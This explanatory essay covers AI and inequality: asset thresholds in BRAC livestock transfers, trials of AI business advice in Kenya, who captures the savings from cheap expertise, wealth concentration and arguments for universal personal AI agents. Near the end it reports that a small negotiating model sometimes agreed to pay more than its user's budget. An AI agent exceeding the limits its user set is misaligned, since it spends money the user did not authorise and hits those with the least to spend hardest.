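Balboni and colleagues compared what each household owned just after receiving the asset with what it owned four years later. Households that started with more than about $504 had increased their assets by 16% on average, while those that started with less had lost 14%. A cow cost about $488, so a household that owned only a cow was just below the threshold. About two thirds of the households started above it, and the rest were typically around $16 below, which was the price of a cart or a cattle shed.

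A small difference in starting assets can matter this much because of how assets grow from one year to the next:

assets next year = (share of earnings saved × earnings) + (1 − share lost to wear) × assets now

Suppose assets lose a tenth of their value each year and a woman saves a quarter of what she earns from them. With only a $488 cow, she sells milk in her own village and earns $160. She saves $40, which doesn't cover the $49 of wear, so her assets fall to $479 by the end of the year and keep shrinking after that. If she also has a $16 cart, she can reach a better market and earn $240. She then saves $60 against $50 of wear, so her assets grow to $514 and keep growing.

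These earnings are invented, but Balboni and colleagues think something like this is the most plausible explanation. Households just above the threshold were more likely to own vehicles such as carts. Nobody could rent a cart for one day a week, and poor women couldn't borrow enough to buy what they lacked. Better food or less stress may also have helped the households that did well.

By 2018 the gap in assets between the two groups had widened by about $540 since the transfer, and households that started above the threshold were also spending more. They had spent less than the others for the first few years because they were putting more of their income into livestock. Some later bought land, which BRAC had not offered.

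Being above the threshold improved a household's chances but did not determine its outcome. A household that lost 14% in four years still had most of the value of a cow. Among women who were under 35 at the start, almost half of those above the threshold still had assets worth at least as much as BRAC's transfer 11 years later, compared with 30% of those below it.

Some people who received no livestock also gained, as fishers without phones did in Kerala. With fewer poor women looking for casual work, wages for women outside the programme were 9% higher in farm work and 11% higher in domestic work than in villages without it.

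### Were the successful women simply more able?

BRAC's trial assigned areas at random, but it did not randomize the few possessions that women already had. A woman who had acquired a cart might have been more capable than her neighbour, and might have done better with a cow because of that ability rather than the cart.

Balboni and colleagues checked this in villages that had not yet joined the programme. Households there that would have passed $504 if they had received a cow did no better over the next four years than households that would have fallen short, so cart owners were not already getting richer. The pattern also held after adjusting for age, schooling, literacy, numeracy, health and anxiety.

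They then compared women who started with the same assets but needed different amounts to succeed. For example, a cow earns more in some villages than in others, so a woman in a good village needs fewer assets. Women above the threshold for their own circumstances gained and women below theirs lost, by about the same amounts as before. This check is less decisive than it looks, since women in good villages would probably build up assets faster even without a threshold. But women who faced a high threshold gained nothing from passing the lower one that applied to others, which gives some support to the threshold explanation.

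The results could also reflect a talent for raising cattle that showed only once a woman had a cow. But that talent would have to jump suddenly at about $504 in assets, which seems unlikely. Ability probably explains some of the differences between households, but not the threshold itself.

Balboni and colleagues also used the women's working hours and earnings to estimate which work would be best for each woman if she had as much capital as her richer neighbours. Before the programme, 98% did only wage work. With enough capital, 90% would do best by specialising in livestock and only 2% by doing only wage work. Even if the increase in cattle owners halved the income from livestock, 69% would still do best by specialising in it. For the 2,283 women in this calculation, the gain would be worth about $16 million a year, while lifting them all to the threshold would have a one-time cost of about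 $1 million.

Before the programme, most of these women couldn't afford a cow, so advice about raising cattle would have been useless to them. Advice about borrowing would not have helped much either, because BRAC's first loans were usually $100 to $200, and Balboni and colleagues estimate that a transfer of that size would have taken fewer than a fifth of the households past the threshold.

Knowledge does seem to matter for people close to the threshold. The threshold was much lower for the 13% of women who had at least a year of schooling. All the women who received a cow were also offered training, so the threshold might have been higher without it. A household might make up a $16 shortfall by learning how to keep a cow healthier or sell milk at a better price, but it can't make up $489 that way.

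### Goats without coaching in Ghana

Because BRAC gave women training and livestock together, the Bangladeshi study can't show whether livestock alone would have been enough. Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues tested this in Ghana for *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor*. Some very poor households got a full programme of livestock, training, weekly visits, a small cash allowance and, for half of them, a savings account. Others got only four goats.

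The full programme raised incomes for at least three years, but the goats alone brought no detectable improvement in living standards after two or three years. Households that received only goats still had more of them than households that got no help, but fewer than those in the full programme, and they seem to have parted with more of their other animals. According to J-PAL's *Graduating the Ultra-Poor in Ghana*, only 164 households were offered the goats alone, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

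The difference may not be due to coaching. The allowance was worth $6 to $9 a week at local prices for three to ten months, which may have kept families from selling a goat to buy food. A chatbot could answer questions about a sick animal at any hour, but it would not give a hungry family food or the money to buy it.

After two years, households that got a savings account without livestock were spending more than households that got no help, but most of the gain had faded by the third year. BRAC has long argued that the parts of such a programme complement each other, and the results from Ghana support this.

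### Modest gains from business training

Business training is closer to what an AI adviser could offer, and it had a poor reputation for years. Of 13 early randomised trials, only one found a statistically significant effect on profits and two on sales, according to the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for "business training doesn't work"*. But most of the trials were small. One in Accra had about 40 tailors. Their monthly incomes averaged 114 cedis with a standard deviation of 123, so a simple comparison would need roughly 1,800 tailors in each group to detect a 10% gain reliably.

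Pooling the trials largely solves this problem. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) combined early and newer results and found that training raised profits and sales by 5–10% on average. The typical course costs $177, and VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs* calculates that a firm earning $100 a month would recover this within 18 months if its profits rose by 10%.

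A $177 grant would add about $9 a month to profits at Sri Lankan rates of return. For a firm earning $100 a month, $177 of training adds $5 to $10 a month. The two gains are about equal, though the comparison mixes countries, and the owner who got the grant may still hold most of its value in stock or equipment. If free AI advice worked as well as a course, a charity could spend the $177 on a grant instead, and the owner would get both gains.

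The 5–10% gain may overstate what training does for a whole town. An earlier review by McKenzie and Woodruff noted that there was little evidence on whether trained firms became more productive or just took customers from their rivals. If a trained hairdresser gains ten customers, all from an untrained rival across the street, this would count as a success in the trial. But her advantage depends on her rival not having the same training, and an AI adviser that both used would remove it.

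### An AI mentor for Kenyan business owners

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI business adviser in Kenya in 2023 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340.

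Half of the owners got free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to give practical advice suited to small Kenyan firms. For example, if an owner asked how to raise money, it would suggest family, friends or an informal savings group instead of venture capital. It usually gave three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

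Over the next two months, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But Otis and colleagues had planned to compare owners whose businesses had performed above and below the median before the trial. The stronger half did about 15% better with the assistant, and the weaker half did about 8% worse. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half's loss is nearly 10%.

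If a stall earning $50 a month loses 10% and a shop earning $200 gains 15%, the shop goes from earning 4 times as much as the stall to about 5.1 times. The loss among weaker businesses is better supported than the gain among stronger ones, which could be due to chance, although the difference between the two halves probably isn't.

The opposite happened when AI helped professionals with writing, where the weakest gained most. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what to ask and which answers to use. Strong and weak owners asked about the same things and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a model to guess from an owner's questions whether she was in the stronger or weaker half, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

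Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. Weaker owners with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely to report discounts or advertising than similar owners without it, 39% of whom reported them. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories.

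Cutting prices can greatly reduce the profit of a business with thin margins. Suppose a stall sells 100 items a week at 50 shillings each, and each costs 40 to supply. Its weekly profit is 1,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 45, she has to sell 200 items a week to earn the same. If she sells no more than before, her profit halves.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) attributes the difference to judgement. It suggests giving the assistant more information about each business, warning users about tactics that destroy their margins, and bringing in a person for important decisions. A current model could do much of this itself, for example by asking about costs before recommending a discount. The trial is therefore weak evidence that today's AI would harm struggling firms.

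The judgement explanation is also less certain than the effect on profits, since Otis and colleagues looked for causes only after seeing the results. Money could explain some of the difference, because they sorted owners by past revenues and profits, and those who earned more probably also had more cash. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, but can cut prices without spending anything. However, weaker owners also turned to advertising, which costs money, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

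### Newer studies of AI advice

In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, against 60.5% for students who didn't. The comparison covers only 52 students, and the difference is barely statistically significant. The study also measured plans rather than earnings, and the tailors in Accra adopted better practices without earning more.

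A small study of an AI business-planning tool, *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), suggests that workshops could be a cheap way to supply judgement. Researchers ran workshops at a small business centre and interviewed ten people about them. Participants helped each other adapt generic text to their own customers and tell accurate answers from ones that only sounded plausible. Ten interviews can't show whether this raised profits, but the weaker owners in Kenya had trouble with the same tasks.

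None of these studies gave the owners money as well as AI advice. Repeating the Accra design with an AI mentor instead of consultants, and with far more owners, could distinguish between the two explanations for the Kenyan results. If weaker owners who got both the mentor and a grant bought stock or equipment that suited their customers and earned more, a lack of money had been holding them back. If they spent the grant on advertising and earned no more than before, the problem was poor judgement.

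## Who is paid when AI makes expertise cheap

When software does an expert's work for almost nothing, the money that used to pay the expert may go to the customer, the company that sells the AI, or the owner of something else the service needs, such as a building or a patent. Economists call this a question of incidence, meaning who gains and loses once prices and wages have adjusted. The answer matters for inequality because people at every income level buy services, but a small minority own most shares.

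### Who gets the $55

Suppose a clinic charges $100 for a scan. It pays a radiologist $60 to read the image, $25 to rent the scanner and $15 for everything else. If an AI system can read the image equally well for $5, the scan costs $55 less to provide.

If anyone can rent a scanner and open a clinic, which economists call free entry, patients get the saving. A clinic that kept charging $100 would lose its patients to a new one charging $90, which would lose them to one charging $80, and so on until the price reached the new cost of $45. This happens only if patients can compare prices and several companies sell the AI.

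If the number of scanners can't grow, their owners get the saving instead. Suppose the town licenses only a few scanners, and they are busy all day at $100 a scan. Cheaper readings don't add appointments, so patients still pay $100. Clinics have $80 left from each scan after paying for the AI and other costs, and because they compete for the scanners, the rent per scan rises from $25 to $80. The rent stays this high only while scanners are scarce. If the town grants more licences, the high rent attracts new scanners and the price of a scan falls towards $45. Land in a city centre can stay scarce for much longer.

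If only one company sells the AI, it can charge almost $60 a reading, because the clinics' only alternative is a radiologist. If radiologists who need work would accept $40, the company couldn't charge more than that, and with free entry a scan would cost $80.

| | Before AI | New clinics can open | Scanners stay scarce | One AI seller, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $100 | $45 | $100 | about $100 |
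| Reading the image | $60 | $5 | $5 | almost $60 |
| Scanner owner | $25 | $25 | $80 | $25 |
| Everything else | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |

The radiologist loses the $60 no matter who gets the saving. But at a price of $45, more people would have scans, and some of them would need a radiologist for something AI can't do.

A free chatbot that explains a medical bill is an extreme case of free entry. The user needs no scanner or clinic, so she keeps the whole benefit. But many kinds of expertise reach people as part of a service that also needs premises, equipment or a licence.

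### Which workers gain from using AI

Many workers will use AI instead of losing their jobs to it, and several studies have found that it helps the weakest workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American software company. The company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers.

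Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their conversations slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant was trained on conversations that included many by the company's best agents, so it could pass on their methods. Agents who had used it stayed more productive even during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it.

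AI can also narrow performance gaps between more and less educated people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14. Everyone then answered more questions without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, but still scored 0.20 standard deviations below better-educated people who had used it.

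A performance gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave an AI assistant to some customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customers' ratings rose for the weaker agents and fell for the top fifth, whose customers also came back with the same problem more often. The best agents spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply, so the tool may have disrupted routines that already worked.

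Other studies have found that AI widens gaps. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 41% of the code from American programmers new to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 28% of the code from the most experienced. They expected the newcomers' greater use of AI to shrink the gap in output. But in later work on more than 160,000 programmers, which Cruces and colleagues summarise, experienced programmers made most of the gains and beginners almost none. AI also helped the stronger speakers more in a university debating competition, and the stronger businesses more in the Kenyan trial.

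*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, offers an explanation for the split. AI narrowed gaps when it supplied knowledge that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good. It widened gaps or did harm when users had to judge which output to accept. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. The explanation fits most of the evidence, though not perfectly, since the Argentines also had to judge the AI's suggestions. Better models should make tasks that require this judgment rarer, which favours weaker workers as long as employers still need them.

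GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* points out that AI could widen the pay gap between occupations even if it narrows the gap within each one. Suppose AI raises a junior lawyer's pay from $80,000 to $100,000 and a senior lawyer's from $200,000 to $220,000, while a cleaner still earns $30,000. The ratio of the senior lawyer's pay to the junior's falls from 2.5 to 2.2, but the ratio of the junior lawyer's pay to the cleaner's rises from 2.7 to 3.3.

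### From productivity to pay

Higher output doesn't always mean higher pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, but managers told them that the assistant had probably raised agents' bonuses, which depended on how quickly they solved problems. The managers also said that companies often raise their targets once too many people reach them. The company could also have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. The best agents gained least from the assistant, though they had supplied many of the examples it learned from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that firms might need to pay such workers for their data.

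Young people may have trouble getting hired at all. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no such gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and basic pay changed little.

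These figures don't show that AI caused the fall. The two groups of occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. But the decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, and it was still growing in mid-2026. The productivity studies could miss this effect because they include only people who already have jobs. A newcomer who would have been 30% more productive with an assistant doesn't benefit if the company no longer needs newcomers.

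In theory, too, more equal skills might not make people more equal. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, assume that AI gives everyone the same draft, which each person then improves. If one writer's unaided work is worth $40 an hour and another's is worth $80, and AI adds $60 to both, their work is now worth $100 and $140. The ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.4, but the better writer is still $40 ahead.

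In Chen and Meng's model, as AI makes expertise cheap, value moves towards things AI can't copy, such as private data, computing capacity and established sales networks. Far fewer people own these assets than have skills. Overall inequality may rise or fall, depending mainly on whether AI is a cheap commodity or a proprietary product, how concentrated the assets are, and how much of their profits firms share with workers. Chen and Meng calibrated the model to published evidence, but the data were not enough to determine which way inequality would go.

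### An IMF model of wages and wealth

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli tried to estimate both effects for Britain in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (International Monetary Fund, 2025). In their model, AI lets capital do some of the tasks in each occupation. This lowers wages in the occupations where it happens and raises total output. It also raises the return on capital, because the supply of capital can't fully keep up with demand.

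An occupation's total wages equal the economy's output, times the occupation's share of that output, times the part of that share that goes to labour. Suppose the economy produces 1,000, legal work and cleaning each account for a tenth of it, and labour gets 70% in both, so lawyers and cleaners each earn 70 in total. AI then takes over some legal tasks, cutting labour's part of legal work to 60%, and the economy's output grows to 1,100. If legal work and cleaning each still account for a tenth of output, lawyers now earn 60% of 110, or 66, and cleaners earn 70% of 110, or 77. The owners of the capital used in legal work get 44 instead of 30.

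The effect on wage inequality depends on whose tasks AI can do. Rockall and colleagues combined a British survey of 28,588 workers from 2016 to 2020 with an index of which jobs AI could affect. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation had mostly affected low-paid workers. Highly paid workers also owned far more wealth and kept more of it in assets such as shares, whose value AI might raise.

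Nobody knows how large the effect of AI will be, so Rockall and colleagues assumed it would match the effect of earlier automation, which raised the share of British income going to capital by 5.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014. They assumed the same rise between 2014 and 2048. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything.

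| Version of the model | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI only replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers' remaining tasks more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces tasks and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

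When AI only replaces tasks, wages fall for the highly paid and rise for the low-paid, so wage inequality falls. But the best-off workers gain more from their capital than they lose in wages, and wealth becomes more unequal.

In the third version, AI can make some people's remaining work more valuable, as it might for a surgeon who no longer writes her own notes. Well-paid jobs score higher on an index of this benefit. In the example above, if legal work grew to 12% of output, lawyers would earn 79 instead of 66. Since the shares must add up to 100%, other occupations' shares would shrink, and if cleaning fell to 9%, cleaners would earn 69, slightly less than before AI. Adding this benefit to the model removes most of the fall in wage inequality but leaves the rise in wealth inequality almost unchanged. When Rockall and colleagues also let the benefit raise productivity generally, average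 wages grew by 1.6%, but the Gini coefficients for wages and wealth changed by the same amounts as before.

The results change most when firms can choose how much AI to adopt. Suppose an AI system costs £30,000 a year and can do half of a worker's job. It saves the firm £40,000 in wages if the worker earns £80,000, but only £12,500 if the worker earns £25,000, so the firm buys it only for the better-paid job. Because AI can do many expensive tasks, firms in the model adopt much more of it, and capital's share of income rises by 10.2 points instead of 5.5. Output grows twice as much, but average wages fall slightly because almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

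Part of the result follows from the model's assumptions. Only 10% of households can invest in productive capital, so a higher return on it is almost bound to make wealth more unequal. Workers also can't change occupation or lose their jobs, and AI creates no new kinds of work. The model is better at showing that the wage gap can shrink while the wealth gap grows than at predicting how large either change will be.

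Rockall and colleagues also simulated a 15% tax on capital, sharing the revenue equally among households. The tax lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cut output by 26.9%, more than AI had added to it, partly because the tax made all capital more expensive, not just AI.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compares scenarios that differ in who owns the gains from automation. In one, a few people own the gains, many low-skilled workers lose tasks, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Households then consume less than they would without automation. In another, with broader ownership, higher productivity and less displacement, they consume more. Bayraktar's rough estimate puts the United States near the border between these outcomes. Because the scenarios differ in several ways, they don't show how much ownership matters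 on its own.

### Who owns the companies

If companies keep the savings from cheap expertise, most Americans will get little of the money. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1% of households owned about half of the stocks and stock funds held by households in 2025, and the richest tenth owned nearly nine tenths. The poorer half owned about 1%.

If AI raised the value of these shares by $1 trillion, the poorer half of the roughly 135 million US households would gain about $160 each, and the richest 1% about $370,000 each. A poorer household would gain about as much by saving $55 on each of three scans. Lower prices therefore matter much more to these households than a rising share market, unless they come to own a much larger part of it.

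Wealth overall is less concentrated than share ownership, mainly because many families own a home, but it is still very unequal. Barr reported that the richest 0.1% of households held 15% of wealth, at least five times as much as the poorer half.

Free access to information did not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated as the internet spread. The richest 1% held about 23% of household wealth in 1990, before the public had access to the web, and now hold 32.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts. The poorer half's share fell from about 3.5% to 2.3%. The internet may have had little to do with these changes. The poorer half's share dropped below 1% after the housing crash of 2008, then recovered during the years when smartphones became common. Barr thought that the internet had raised living standards and probably also increased inequality, because it helped people in information-heavy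 jobs such as accounting more than it helped construction workers.

Even fewer people control the leading AI companies than own them. Anthropic's structure, which it disclosed when it filed to go public on October 26, 2026, gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

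Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would spread the wealth, but they can do so without losing the vote. A nurse who buys Anthropic shares through her pension would share in any profits but have almost no say in what the company does. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and the founders of Google also control their companies through shares with extra votes, while a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

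### Does equal information leave only capital?

Some researchers argue that owners of capital would gain even if everybody had excellent AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the difficulty of drawing useful conclusions from public information. Someone who can understand a thousand-page planning document has an advantage over people who can't. If AI lets everyone understand it, the remaining advantage is the ability to act on it, which usually takes money.

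Suppose the document implies that land beside a future railway station will double in value. Today, perhaps one surveyor would notice and find a backer. With AI, every tenant in the area could find out, but only people with a few hundred thousand dollars could buy a plot. Vincent and colleagues think this will push investors to pool their money into ever larger funds run by a few people or AI systems, and in the extreme lead to what they call a "capital singularity", with most power in very few hands. They want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over how that information is used.

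The argument is persuasive about tenants but weaker about the largest investors. If hundreds of investors can all see that the land will double in value, they bid up the price until most of the profit goes to the farmer who already owns it. An investor with $10 billion then does no better than one with $1 million. Capital gives an advantage only where few people can afford to take part, as with a new chip factory. Bach and colleagues' Swedish data are also evidence against the idea that information makes the rich richer, since the wealthiest households did no better than a passive portfolio with the same risks. Vincent and colleagues set out a position and don't test it with data.

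The main reply is that competition between AI companies will pass the gains to users. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. If a model slightly behind the best could read scans well enough, an AI company that charged clinics $60 a reading would soon lose them to a free rival.

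Cheaper AI doesn't lower the other costs, however. Once the reading costs $5, a 13-fold fall in its price saves at most another $4.62, while the scanner and everything else still cost $40. Vincent and colleagues similarly argue that making full use of freely available models takes capital.

Competition also affects customers differently from the experts whom AI replaces. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) modelled three groups of workers. In their model, people whose work AI can do, such as translators and routine coders, can't earn more than AI costs for the same work, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper. Wages rise in line with the economy for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but can't replace, and faster for the engineers and researchers needed to build AI.

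In the model, a single company that controls AI keeps the price high and sells less than competing companies would. Translators' wages then fall less and engineers' wages rise less, so wages are more equal than under competition. But the economy is smaller, and the company keeps a profit. A translator might therefore prefer the monopoly, though her customers would be better off with competition. Since competition produces more, taxes and transfers could in principle leave every group of workers better off than before AI.

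Barr worried that competition might not last. AI development rewards companies with the most data and computing power, and AI now speeds up the making of better AI, which could keep the leaders ahead. So far the leaders don't appear to be earning monopoly profits. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

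That loss suggests that some of what customers pay for AI goes to the owners of chips and data centres, who are in the same position as scanner owners when scanners are scarce. The supply of chips and data centres can grow, unlike that of land in a city centre, so high prices should eventually attract enough new supply to bring them down. How long that takes depends on how quickly demand for AI grows and how many companies can afford to build.

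## The claim that AI for everyone prevents concentration of power

If the owners of chips, data centres and AI companies keep most of what AI earns, they may gain power as well as money. Power is concentrated when a few people, firms or governments can decide outcomes for everyone else without effective checks. Meta and OpenAI both say the way to avoid this is to give everyone AI, although OpenAI adds that access alone is not enough.

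### What the companies claim

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for this claim in an essay that Meta published in August 2026. He wants everybody to have a personal agent, an AI system that acts on its user's behalf, with abilities beyond any human's. He argues that people with these agents would compete with one another and keep companies and governments in check. Most other labs, he says, build AI for companies and governments, so power will shift towards those institutions if the other labs lead.

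OpenAI had made similar claims earlier in the year. In April, Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power in a decentralised way. In June, Altman and Pachocki listed giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" as one of OpenAI's three main goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that it offers ChatGPT free so that everyone can take part, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. That threshold is a weak test of broad access, since most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000.

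But OpenAI also asks for things that a free chatbot can't provide. Altman wrote that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI. Altman and Pachocki want public oversight and an international organisation that could help countries slow the most advanced AI development when necessary. The policy agenda mentions public wealth funds and tax changes. Zuckerberg relies much more heavily on access to AI.

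### From one superintelligent lawyer to billions

Zuckerberg's argument has five steps:

1. People want different things, so neither a single AI nor a small group controlling one can serve everybody well.
2. Anyone who alone had superintelligence could beat everyone else in court, in business or at breaking into computers.
3. If everybody has it, nobody has that advantage.
4. People with similar abilities and competing interests keep one another, and large institutions, in check.
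5. So the way to prevent a concentration of power is to give everybody superintelligence.

His examples of the lawyer and the business support the second and third steps. He writes that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if every business had it, the economy would be more dynamic and prosperity more widely shared.

A numerical version of the lawyer example shows where this holds. Suppose each side's chance of winning a case equals its share of the total hours of legal work. A tenant puts in 1 hour and her landlord's lawyer puts in 9, so she has a 10% chance. Then an AI lawyer that can do 90 hours of work becomes available.

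| | Tenant's hours | Landlord's hours | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only the landlord has AI | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Both have the same AI | 91 | 99 | 48% |
| Both have AI, and the landlord buys ten times as much | 91 | 909 | 9% |

Zuckerberg is right that wide access removes the advantage of being the only one with AI. When both sides have the same AI, the tenant has almost the same chance of winning as the landlord, and a far better chance than before AI existed. But if the landlord buys ten times as much AI as she does, her chance falls back to about what it was before AI.

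The example leaves out the merits of the case, and it assumes that extra work always helps. If work beyond the first 90 hours made no difference, the tenant would have an even chance however much AI the landlord bought.

The argument therefore holds only if people have AI of similar quality and in similar amounts, they can act on what it tells them, their rivals have no other important advantage, and the company that supplies the AI gains no power by doing so.

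### Free versions, an auction and restricted models

Meta plans to auction computing power beyond what its free version provides, so people won't all have the same amount of AI. Zuckerberg says the auction will direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But according to a post on Jeremy Daly's blog, an auction directs it to whoever pays the most. Suppose a tenant desperate to keep her home can spend only $30, while a landlord will pay $100 for help with a minor dispute about a fence. The landlord gets the computing power, although the tenant needs it more. The post adds that computing power can be auctioned only while it is scarce, and then the wealthy get more of it.

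Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, think the free version could still be good enough for most purposes where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. They distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Someone who can afford a thousand agents is more like an employer with a large staff than the owner of a better tool, although a thousand nearly identical agents may do little more than a few. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic systems while inequality continues in the most valuable uses.

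Other parts of Zuckerberg's essay imply that differences in computing power and model quality matter a great deal. He expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals partly because more computing power will get them "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If so, a landlord with more computing power will also get more out of a model than his tenant. Zuckerberg also considers a lead of even two months in model quality incredibly valuable to an AI company. Such a lead would probably also help one side in a dispute between two people, unless the dispute is simple.

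Most people can't buy some of the strongest models at any price. In August, OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected cybersecurity defenders, and Anthropic had run a similar programme for its Mythos model, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. In November, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. These limits probably matter little to a tenant or a patient, since neither needs help finding flaws in software. They matter more to a small security firm competing with an approved rival.

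### AI agents that bargain with each other

Experiments in which AI agents negotiate for people give some idea of how much a weaker agent costs its user. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then haggled without further human involvement.

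Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent ran on Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one to the same buyer for $38.

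People with weaker agents didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A disadvantage that people don't notice is harder to correct, because they rarely replace a product that seems to work. However, the sums were small, and the participants were colleagues trading in a friendly office.

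Weaker agents also did worse in simulated purchases of cars, electronics and property. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models act as buyers and sellers of 50 real products. Their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models they tested. A weaker model got about 9.5% less when it replaced the seller, and paid 1–2% more when it replaced the buyer, which is up to about $600 on a $30,000 car. Most people deal with companies as buyers, so the smaller loss is probably more relevant, although they are sellers when they negotiate their pay.

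The weakest models also sometimes ignored their instructions. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened only when the budget was below the product's normal price, so it put the users with the least to spend at risk. But agents with generous budgets bargained less hard and sometimes paid more than they had to.

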